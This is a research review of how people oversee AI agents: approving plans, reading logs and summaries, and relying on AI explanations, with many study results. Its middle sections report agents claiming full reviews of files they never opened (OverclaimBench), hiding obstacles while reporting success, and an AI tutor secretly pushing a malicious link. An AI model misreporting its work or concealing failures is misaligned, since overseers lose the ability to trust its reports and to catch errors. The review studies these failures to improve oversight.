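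Agents sometimes failed even with a good plan. Of 717 tasks with a top-rated plan, 235 (33%) had the wrong outcome. In a travel task, the agent had a correct plan but often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people approved or corrected each action as the agent worked, the success rate in that task rose from 3–6% to 22–23%.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5, so a current one would make far fewer of these mistakes. The participants were crowd workers who handled imaginary money and earned a five-pence bonus for each good plan. But their main difficulty, that a neatly numbered plan looks right when it covers most of the request, probably doesn't depend on the model. Even a careful reader can't find errors that aren't in the plan. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a single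 action, such as a wrong account number in a payment.

People judge plans better when they can check them against explicit rules. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used tasks written in a formal planning language and found that people's trust depended mainly on whether a plan was correct. The language model's explanations helped people evaluate the plans more accurately but had little effect on trust.

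Planning with an agent can also help by prompting people to say what they want. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), 24 people built spreadsheets with an agent, with and without a mode that drew up a plan first. Tasks took longer with planning (10.4 minutes, against 8.8), but the finished spreadsheets needed fewer rounds of correction (1.4, against 2.2). Only 10 of the 24 people changed the first plan, and only 2 edited it directly. The agent's clarifying questions seem to have helped more than reviewing the plan. When people planned first, 37% of their new requirements came from answering those questions and 10% from refining the agent's work.

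*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) reports that richer editing tools made revising a plan feel easier but did not improve the final plans. People still had to check that a change in one place had not broken something elsewhere.

### Watching the log

The travel task suggests that following an agent's actions catches errors that could not appear in its plan. But the 17 experienced developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) rarely watched their coding agents work. They set limits in advance, drafted plans with the agent and reviewed its output afterwards. Most never set out to read the agent's reasoning, and those who looked at it mostly skimmed.

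One likely reason is that the developers had cut the work into small tasks that finished quickly. But several treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, so they checked it and skipped everything in between. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer, however, approved every line because colleagues might ask in a meeting how the code worked. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the interviewers did. Interviews also can't show how many errors these shortcuts let through.

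In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of surveyed practitioners said they review an agent's changes step by step. Several interviewees skipped the agent's displayed reasoning because there was too much of it. One felt that following it closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". People asked to approve every action get used to the prompts, so requiring approval is not a simple solution. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity have identified this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

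A clearer display makes a log easier to absorb. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people who reviewed a finished run as a workflow remembered more of the agent's major steps than people who reviewed it as a chat. But knowing the steps isn't enough to find a faulty one. In one test run, the agent read the existing product reviews but didn't use them to filter out old reviews before updating a Google Sheet. Both steps would look sensible in a list, so the list wouldn't reveal the mistake.

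### Summaries of a finished run

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested whether better summaries of an agent's log help people judge its answer. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser.

In the first study, people used the existing display, which lists the agent's plan, its actions and short summaries of them beside screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In the most common error, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Six participants encountered this error, and three of them noticed it.

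The second study compared three ways to summarize a finished run. Each participant judged three answers per design, two of them wrong.

| Design | What the reader sees | Wrong answers recognized | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main actions in order | 9 of 23 | 391 s |
| Citation | A short justification with links to screenshots | 12 of 23 | 390 s |
| Specification | A checklist of what a right answer requires, plus the agent's assumptions | 15 of 23 | 525 s |

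The counts follow from the published percentages. People who accepted a wrong answer most often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it shows a sensible sequence of steps but hides the mistakes within them. The specification directs attention to the answer. It also lists assumptions the agent made without being asked, such as that a family buying a museum membership doesn't want to bring guests. Readers took about a third longer with the specification, though, and went back to the full log more often. Each design had its own set of tasks, which may explain some of the difference in accuracy.

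For the final study, the researchers built an interface around the specification. Each requirement had a green check mark, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant passages and screenshots in the log. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original display. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original | New | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
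|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when people recognized a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' *g* expresses a difference between two averages in units of the typical spread of the data:

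*g* = J × (new average − original average) / standard deviation

J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate effects. People who recognized a wrong answer did so 41 seconds sooner with the new interface, and the standard deviation of these times was about 62 seconds. Dividing the time difference by the standard deviation gives 0.67, and multiplying by J lowers it to 0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

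With 12 participants, even a medium effect is uncertain. The intervals for the 41-second saving and for accuracy both include zero, and the accuracy interval ranges from a medium loss to a large gain. Only the interval for the increase in confidence excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. The time comparison also includes only the cases in which people succeeded, and these did not involve the same people and tasks under both displays.

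Right judgements rose from 35 to 37 with the new interface, but the study offers no sign that people caught more errors with it. The published averages imply that people recognized 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The whole improvement came from two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the original display. A sample of 24 can't rule out a real difference, since by a rough calculation the new interface could have raised or lowered the share of errors caught by nearly 30 percentage points.

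The check marks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's trace, so a requirement wrongly recorded there as met still got a green mark. This gave readers a visible reason to believe the mistake. Generating the marks automatically could add more errors.

### Reports of work the agent did not do

Many people read only the final report, which is the easiest of the three texts for an agent to get wrong without anyone noticing. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses OverclaimBench, a set of five review tasks, to measure how often this happens. The tasks are to plan a software team's work from its backlog, check a collection of mathematical proofs, audit the security of a billing service, review a cloud infrastructure configuration, and decide whether a payments service is ready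 for release. Each model can take in all the files for a task at once, so an agent that skipped a file had room to read it.

The test compares each agent's report with its trace in three steps.

1. For every file, a program finds the lines that appear in no other file.
2. It searches the results of the agent's tool calls for those lines. A file counts as touched if at least one of its unique lines reached the agent or one of its subagents, the helper agents to which it can hand parts of the work. Seeing the file's name is not enough.
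3. If the agent left any file untouched, an AI judge compares the list of untouched files with the report. It decides whether the agent admitted the gap, left it unmentioned, or claimed to have reviewed everything.

Only the third step requires judgement, and none involves deciding whether the agent meant to mislead. Each task also contained one to four planted defects. The researchers ran 12 models, most of them 20 times on each task, for 1,140 runs in total.

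| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and did not mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one required file unopened. In 80.4% of these runs, the agent's report was misleading because it falsely claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. When a report mentioned no gap, there was at least a 63% chance that the agent had left a required file unopened.

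Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. The misses were caused by unread lines, not by the false claim. Agents found 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, partly because many of them were reviewing the proofs, where the defects were hard to find, but their readers knew that somebody still had to look at the rest.

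Every model misled its reader in more than half of its incomplete runs, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. They did so in different ways. Grok 4.6 falsely claimed a full review in only 8 of its 100 runs but left a gap unmentioned in 54. Training has not removed the problem. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had made false claims about its own actions. OpenAI attributed these to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and then trained o3 to admit when it could not do a task. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled readers in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

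These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. The researchers chose large, nested collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. But the test for reading is lenient. Of the runs that touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines, and none of these count as incomplete.

In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the main agent's use of subagents. When they required it, more runs touched every file. But the share of reports on incomplete runs that were misleading rose for the Claude models and stayed near 100% for the GPT models. A main agent may lack information about what its subagents skipped. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

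A reviewer with access to the trace could use a script to compare the files they asked for with the files the agent opened, which would take almost none of their time. A script can check any claimed action that the trace records, such as running a test or sending a message. It can't check a claim that the files contain no problems, since even the agents that opened every file missed a third of the defects.

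### Obstacles that go unreported

An agent can also mislead by omitting obstacles that kept it from doing the work properly. Smyth and colleagues describe an experiment by Guo and colleagues (2026), who made tasks impossible with broken tools, missing files or decoy sources and found that agents would conceal the obstacle and report success. The agents in OverclaimBench faced no such obstacles, so misleading reports also occur on feasible tasks.

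*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) proposes a procedure for revealing such obstacles. Before carrying out a plan, the agent has to look for ambiguities and ask the user about the important ones. Before it reports, a failed tool call or a material departure from the plan triggers a review of what it changed. By default, ten tool calls or five minutes of work trigger a review of the results. The triggers are more reliable than an instruction to be honest, because software can detect a failed tool call without relying on the agent's judgement, although the agent still writes the account of what went wrong.

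Users notice some of these failures. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 complaints from Reddit posts about how agents had handled delegated work. In 10.3% of the complaints, the agent had reported actions it never took, and in 11.5% it had departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan. These percentages don't measure how often such failures happen, because they depend on what people post about. In a separate survey, 73 experienced users rated more severe kinds of failure as harder to notice, so complaints probably underrepresent the most severe failures.

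### Accepting finished work

Some of these failures would do little harm if people checked finished work well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well 36 people who knew basic Python did this. Each person completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that the automatic checks caught, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect that they missed. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functionality.

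Participants missed the silent defect in 43 of 71 tasks, or 61%. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement as 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on those where they caught it, though some of the extra time must have gone into repairs.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants went beyond the required automatic check, but often their extra checks could not have exposed the defect. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have revealed this, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not have. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 tasks, recognized what it meant in 30 of them, and fixed the code in 26. They fixed two more defects in other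 ways.

Self-described beginners caught 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. After people saw how their first three solutions had done, they caught 51% of the defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first, but their confidence barely changed.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. When a silent defect came directly after a task with failing checks, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, and the defects varied in difficulty, with catch rates from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds up, reviewers will be least alert when an agent's work is usually good, which is when they have the strongest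 reason to read only its report.

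## Explanations and reliance on AI answers

AI systems usually give reasons for their answers. A chatbot that advises a purchasing manager to sign a supply contract, for example, will usually explain why. Many designers hope that these reasons will let readers tell right answers from wrong ones, on the assumption that a bad recommendation would rest on weak or false reasons. If so, a reviewer could judge an AI's conclusion from a few sentences without returning to the source.

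### Accepting right answers and wrong ones

To test whether explanations help people tell when an AI is wrong, researchers give people questions with the AI's answers, some of them incorrect. They compare how often people accept the right answers and the wrong ones, with and without an explanation. If explanations help, the gap between the two acceptance rates should be wider with them.

Suppose an AI makes recommendations on 100 contracts and 80 of them are right.

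| | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 56 of 80 (70%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 20 (50%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Right decisions overall | 66% | 78% |
| Right decisions where the AI was wrong | 50% | 30% |

With reasons, average accuracy rises by 12 points, while accuracy on the AI's errors falls by 20. The managers are no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, since the gap between the two acceptance rates is 20 points in both columns. They have only become readier to accept whatever the AI recommends, and this helps on average because the AI is usually right. In general:

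change in accuracy = p × R − (1 − p) × W

Here p is the share of the AI's answers that are right, R is the rise in acceptance of right answers, and W is the rise in acceptance of wrong ones. In the example, accuracy rises by 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 20 = 12 points. If the AI were right only half the time, the same change in behaviour would leave accuracy unchanged. An experiment's average result therefore depends heavily on the accuracy of the AI the researchers chose.

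In the example, the reasons prevent 16 mistaken rejections and cause 4 mistaken acceptances, so they do more harm than good if a mistaken acceptance is more than four times as bad as a mistaken rejection.

### Early experiments

By 2020, several studies had reported that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in each of these studies the AI alone did better than people working with it. In one test on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75%, and the AI alone 87%. When the AI is that much stronger, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy.

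Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI about as accurate as unaided people. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw its recommendation with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation, which was highlighting on influential words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. Participants could earn a bonus for high accuracy, but on the reviews, simply copying the AI was not accurate enough to earn it.

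People working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any task. They raised accuracy when the AI was right, but lowered it when the AI was wrong on the beer reviews and the logic questions. On the book reviews, accuracy when the AI was wrong rose by about 5 points, perhaps because most people could easily spot those errors and learned to discount the AI.

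The researchers also tried explaining the second most likely answer, explaining it only when the AI was unsure, and replacing the AI's explanations with human-written ones. None of these changes significantly improved accuracy, but participants still liked the explanations. On the logic questions, 63% of participants given human-written explanations adapted to the AI's confidence called the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the confidence score, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

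*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations with source material as help for checking claims. Each of 80 crowd workers received 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify from Wikipedia. Sixteen workers saw each version of the help. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly.

| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
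|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People took 1.0 minutes per claim with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the ten passages. The passages came to about 1,900 words, which would take an average reader eight minutes, so even the slower group skimmed. Overall accuracy was similar, at 74% with the explanation and 73% with the passages, but where ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help.

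Over 100 claims, showing the explanation instead of the passages would prevent about six errors where ChatGPT was right, add about four where it was wrong, and save two and a half hours. That could be worthwhile for someone checking trivia but not for someone checking a safety report, where the added errors might be more serious than the ones prevented.

Showing people both sides of the argument removed much of the overreliance, but it also removed most of the benefit when ChatGPT was right. People given both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, no less than people given the passages alone.

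Si and colleagues had no group that saw ChatGPT's verdict without its reasons, so some of the harm may come from the verdict itself. Their study is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of reasons than the comparison by Bansal and colleagues, in which everyone with an AI saw its recommendation.

### People and AI together

A much larger body of experiments tests whether people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, combinations performed better than people alone, by a medium-to-large margin (Hedges' *g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). The shortfall was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27) in tasks where people chose among fixed options,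 as they do in most review decisions.

Where people were better than the AI, the combination of the two beat either alone (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments, which used the same design for different tasks, showed both patterns. In identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. In more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. If so, reviewers may struggle to supervise an AI that outperforms them.

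Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to either measure. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers put less effort into explanations and more into dividing the work between people and AI. However, an average effect near zero could result from a gain when the AI is right and a loss when it is wrong, the pattern Bansal and colleagues found.

The same team now keeps the analysis up to date with AI agents that search for studies, select them and extract the results. The new version covers only generative AI, and its October 2026 release includes 1,955 results from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included a measure of the AI alone, people working with AI again did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g*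 = −0.35).

This time explanations did go with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). The paper reports no such link for gains over the better of people alone and AI alone. If explanations make people more willing to accept the AI's answers, this pattern would appear wherever the AI performs better than the people using it. But the analysis does not separate right AI answers from wrong ones, and experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. The team made many such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing and treats them as leads for future experiments.

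### Why explanations persuade

According to one account, readers who can't judge an explanation's content take detailed, orderly reasons as evidence that the system knows the subject. Explanations would then make readers more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Psychologists have found that people accept explanations with little content, or with content that experts consider irrelevant, and that superficial cues matter more to people who lack time or knowledge.

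The signal account predicts that a detailed, well-organized summary will raise approval of sound and faulty work by about the same amount. Adding reasons would raise approval further, and only a visible flaw, such as a contradiction, would make the reader suspicious.

In a second account, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain from checking, and accept the answer when checking isn't worth the trouble. On this view, explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because reading and testing them takes about as much effort as doing the task, and explanations that make checking easier should reduce it. The researchers tested this by having people solve mazes with a simulated AI, varying the difficulty of the maze and the explanation,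 and the pay for a right answer.

Suppose a reader deciding whether to check an AI's answer thinks there is a 5% chance that it is wrong, that a check would reveal 80% of errors, and that an undetected error would cost $50. The check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $50 = $2, or 72 seconds if the reader's time is worth $100 an hour. An explanation that cuts the check from three minutes to one therefore makes it worth doing. But if the same explanation is so convincing that the reader now puts the chance of error at 2%, the check is worth only 80 cents, or 29 seconds, and the reader skips it.

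Both accounts can therefore be true of the same explanation, which may make checking easier and also make it seem unnecessary. For summaries, the effort account predicts that people will check short sources more than long ones, and will check more when an error would harm them personally. It also predicts that a summary that shows readers where to look will help more than one that only gives conclusions.

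In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. For example, a person can check a route drawn through a maze by following it to see whether it hits a wall. Highlighting a word in a beer review doesn't allow this kind of check, because a review can contain "delicious" and still be negative.

This predicts that a summary will help reviewers catch some errors but not others. If the half-page summary gave the wrong notice period and cited page 41, the manager could find the right one in seconds. If it instead recommended signing because the price is fixed and liability is limited, the manager could confirm both reasons and still sign a bad contract, because the summary left out the reason to refuse.

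The accounts differ most clearly on remedies. If people skip checks because checking isn't worth the effort, an employer can make it worthwhile, for example by holding reviewers responsible for what they approve. But if the AI's explanation gives readers nothing to verify, even a more motivated reader has to go back to the source, and the explanation has saved no time.

### Reasons, sources and contradictions

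*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct recent test of explanations. In a preregistered experiment, 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from an AI called Theta, and half of the answers were wrong. The answer appeared alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three web links, or with both. The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

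The first two columns below are the study's results. The last two are calculated from them for an AI that is right half the time, as Theta was, and for one that is right 90% of the time.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy, AI right 50% | Accuracy, AI right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Reasons | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
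| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Reasons and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding reasons raised acceptance of both. Adding links raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, which designers had hoped reasons would do. For an AI that is right 90% of the time, reasons alone would still give higher average accuracy than links alone, but people would accept 83% of its errors with reasons and 68% with links. The last column assumes that people would treat a more accurate AI the same way, but they would probably trust it more.

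The ratings support the signal account. On a seven-point scale for how well the response justified its answer, people rated responses with reasons 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Reasons also made people more confident, whether the answer was right or wrong, and less curious. Among responses without links, adding reasons to a wrong answer cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%.

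Readers noticed contradictions in the explanations. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. The researchers had not planned the contradictions, which occurred in only three questions, so something else about those questions may account for part of the difference. Si and colleagues also found that, among people who rejected a wrong ChatGPT explanation without seeing the passages, 41% pointed to a contradiction within it.

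The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages. People opened one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could, so some of the effect of links may come from people trusting an answer just because it cites something. When they did open a link, they spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes instead of 1.1).

Kim and colleagues also had 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Many of them thought its reasons described how it had reached the answer, especially when the reasons came in numbered steps. The reasons support the answer, but they may not describe how ChatGPT reached it, and users have no reliable way to find out.

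### When reading the reasons takes longer than the task

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested explanations on a task that takes only seconds. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, for instance because it credited effort instead of talent. GPT-4's verdicts were right 80% of the time. Depending on the condition, participants saw the verdict alone, with written reasons, with the relevant words highlighted, or with both.

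People took about 6 seconds per item with the AI's verdict alone, 11 with written reasons and 12 with highlighting. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. Written reasons made people accept more of the AI's answers, right or wrong. Across both groups of participants, people accepted 71% of wrong verdicts when they saw the verdict alone and 77% when they also saw written reasons, and they rejected 17% and 14% of right verdicts. Highlighting had no significant effect on how often people accepted wrong verdicts or rejected right ones. Highlighting saved time for the law students in the study by Nielsen and colleagues, but they had to search a long document, whereas these participants had only a sentence or two to read.

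Written reasons that took longer to read than the task took to do still made people more compliant, though they cannot have reduced the effort of checking. This fits the signal account better than the effort account.

The tutors accepted fewer of the AI's errors than the others did (66% against 76% when shown only the verdict), but they also rejected more of its right answers (21% against 13%). Across all conditions, the tutors were right 71% of the time and the others 75%, while the AI alone would have been right 80% of the time. If a wrong acceptance does far more harm than a wrong rejection, the tutors were still the better reviewers.

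### Evidence within reach

Explanations seem to do less harm when checking takes only a click. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking sites, half of which the AI had judged wrongly. One group saw only the verdict and a certainty score, another also saw reasons for the verdict, and a third saw reasons for the AI's certainty or doubt. Everyone could open the two documents behind the verdict in the same window. For each claim, they chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

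| Group | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts. In every group, people used right verdicts 37 to 39 percentage points more often than wrong ones. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people accepted right answers at most about 5 percentage points more often than wrong ones. Their experiment used harder questions, and the evidence was on other websites.

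People who saw the AI's reasons opened less of the evidence, so the reasons replaced some checking. Their judgements were not measurably worse, though the study could have missed a difference of a few points. Warren and colleagues conclude that reasons need not cause overreliance when people can also check the evidence. Participants used the reasons and the evidence together, and one wrote that reading the explanation sometimes made it possible to "spot errors in the AI's logic".

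The study's design made it easier to be careful than it usually is in review. Participants faced no penalty for choosing to do more research, while a reviewer with forty items waiting has to spend an evening on it. The researchers had also selected the evidence, so participants didn't have to search sixty pages for the relevant passage. In early trials, people were so absorbed in the documents that they largely ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict, and added a time limit of five minutes per claim.

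### Showing answers or sharing out the work

All these experiments ask people to judge an AI's finished answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared that with splitting the question into parts. They used GPT-5-mini on tasks that included looking up facts, understanding long texts, answering expert science questions and spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI assistant. They tested both kinds of help on the questions where the model was least confident, because a reviewer should be most useful there.

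In one condition, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the other, the model broke the question into smaller tasks, people answered the ones the model was unsure about, and the model combined the results. The findings cover 122 questions, 46 that the model had answered correctly and 76 that it had not.

| Help | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
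|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two answers with explanations | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Question split into subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Showing people two AI answers with explanations raised their accuracy by 17 points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5 points, which could easily be chance. In those cases, people still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. They were right 22% of the time when they adopted a suggestion and 29% of the time when they rejected its suggestions.

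Splitting the question into subtasks avoided this lopsided pattern, but mainly because it did not significantly help in either case. Xu and colleagues attribute the lack of overreliance to people working on the subtasks without seeing the model's answers. But elsewhere they describe an interface that showed the model's proposed answer to each subtask, so the cause is uncertain.

The average for subtasks also hides large differences between types of question. Splitting helped with questions that require several separate facts, which people could look up one by one, but it scored zero on the deception questions. In one conversation about gardening, an AI tutor secretly tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The model divided the case into ten subtasks about gardening, and none of them covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. People cannot fix this kind of failure by answering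 every subtask correctly. A summary fails in the same way if it covers a document's topic but not the reviewer's question.

When Xu and colleagues examined individual cases, they found that the effort needed to check a suggestion explained much of the pattern. Suggestions helped when they narrowed a long text to one idea that a person could check, or when they were close enough to correct that the error was easy to fix. They did harm on tedious questions, such as deeply nested logical expressions, where a careful person working alone could get the answer but a suggestion let people avoid the work. This supports the accounts of Vasconcelos and colleagues and of Fok and Weld, although it rests on the researchers' reading of a few dozen questions.

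The wider study also shows that reviewers may be able to add little accuracy. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of all questions. The best rule for choosing between the two answers was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. The participants were not experts, and specialists would probably have corrected more errors.

### Training on approval

Earlier raters' judgements partly shape the explanations that reviewers read. Developers train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and Kim and colleagues suggest that models explain themselves by default because raters prefer longer and more detailed responses. Raters who can't tell whether an answer is correct can only judge it by how correct it seems.

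Researchers have found that training a model on reviewers' approval can raise the share of its answers that reviewers approve without raising the share that are correct. The same reviewers then pass more wrong answers than before. Such training may also remove warning signs that people now use, such as explanations that contradict themselves. Raters mark these explanations down, so a model can earn a better rating by making its reasons consistent, even if the answer is still wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people accepted wrong answers 13 percentage points more often when the reasons were consistent.

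## Fluency, anchoring and satisficing

Suppose the pull request that adds a timeout to the online shop's payment calls comes with a tidy AI-written summary that begins "Low risk". A change to one of the seven files also removes the check that stops the shop from charging a customer twice, and the reviewer approves the pull request anyway.

Psychologists have described three mechanisms that could lead to this mistake. In fluency, the summary's claims seem true because it is easy to read. In anchoring, the reviewer sees "low risk" before forming an opinion, and their opinion shifts toward that label. In satisficing, the reviewer treats "low risk" as a good enough answer and stops looking. A remedy for one may not help with the others. For example, moving the label to the end of the summary won't get a reviewer to open five more files if they stopped because that seemed like too much work.

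### Easy text seems truer

Information is fluent when it takes little mental effort to process, often because it resembles something the reader already knows (Adam Alter, psychologist, interview on Edge). *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists sources of fluency that have no bearing on whether a statement is true, such as strong contrast, legible handwriting, clear sound and a familiar accent.

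In the founding experiment, reported in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999), 229 students judged whether 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true. The statements appeared on a white background, some in colours that were easy to read (blue and red) and others in colours that were harder to read (green, yellow and light blue). The students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than the others, which they judged true about as often as chance. The effect was small (*d* = 0.13, on a scale similar to Hedges' *g*). Repeating a statement has a larger effect, averaging 0.49 in a 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues.

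Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer found a similar effect in 2006 with shares. People expected invented companies with easily pronounced names to do better, and real shares with pronounceable ticker codes rose more on their first day of trading.

Language models write grammatical, orderly prose whether or not the claims in it are right. Clumsy writing used to give reviewers some warning that the author of a description had been careless, and AI-written descriptions seldom give that warning. But the evidence that fluency itself affects readers' judgment comes mostly from laboratory tests of short statements. The experiments on AI explanations don't isolate the effect of fluency, because adding reasons to an answer changes its content as well as how it reads.

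### A first verdict pulls later ones

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic demonstration of anchoring in 1974. Participants watched a wheel of fortune that the experimenters had rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65.

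Unlike the wheel's number, an AI's "low risk" verdict usually carries some information, so a reviewer who shifts their judgment toward it may be reasoning well. Anchoring is any shift beyond what the verdict justifies as evidence.

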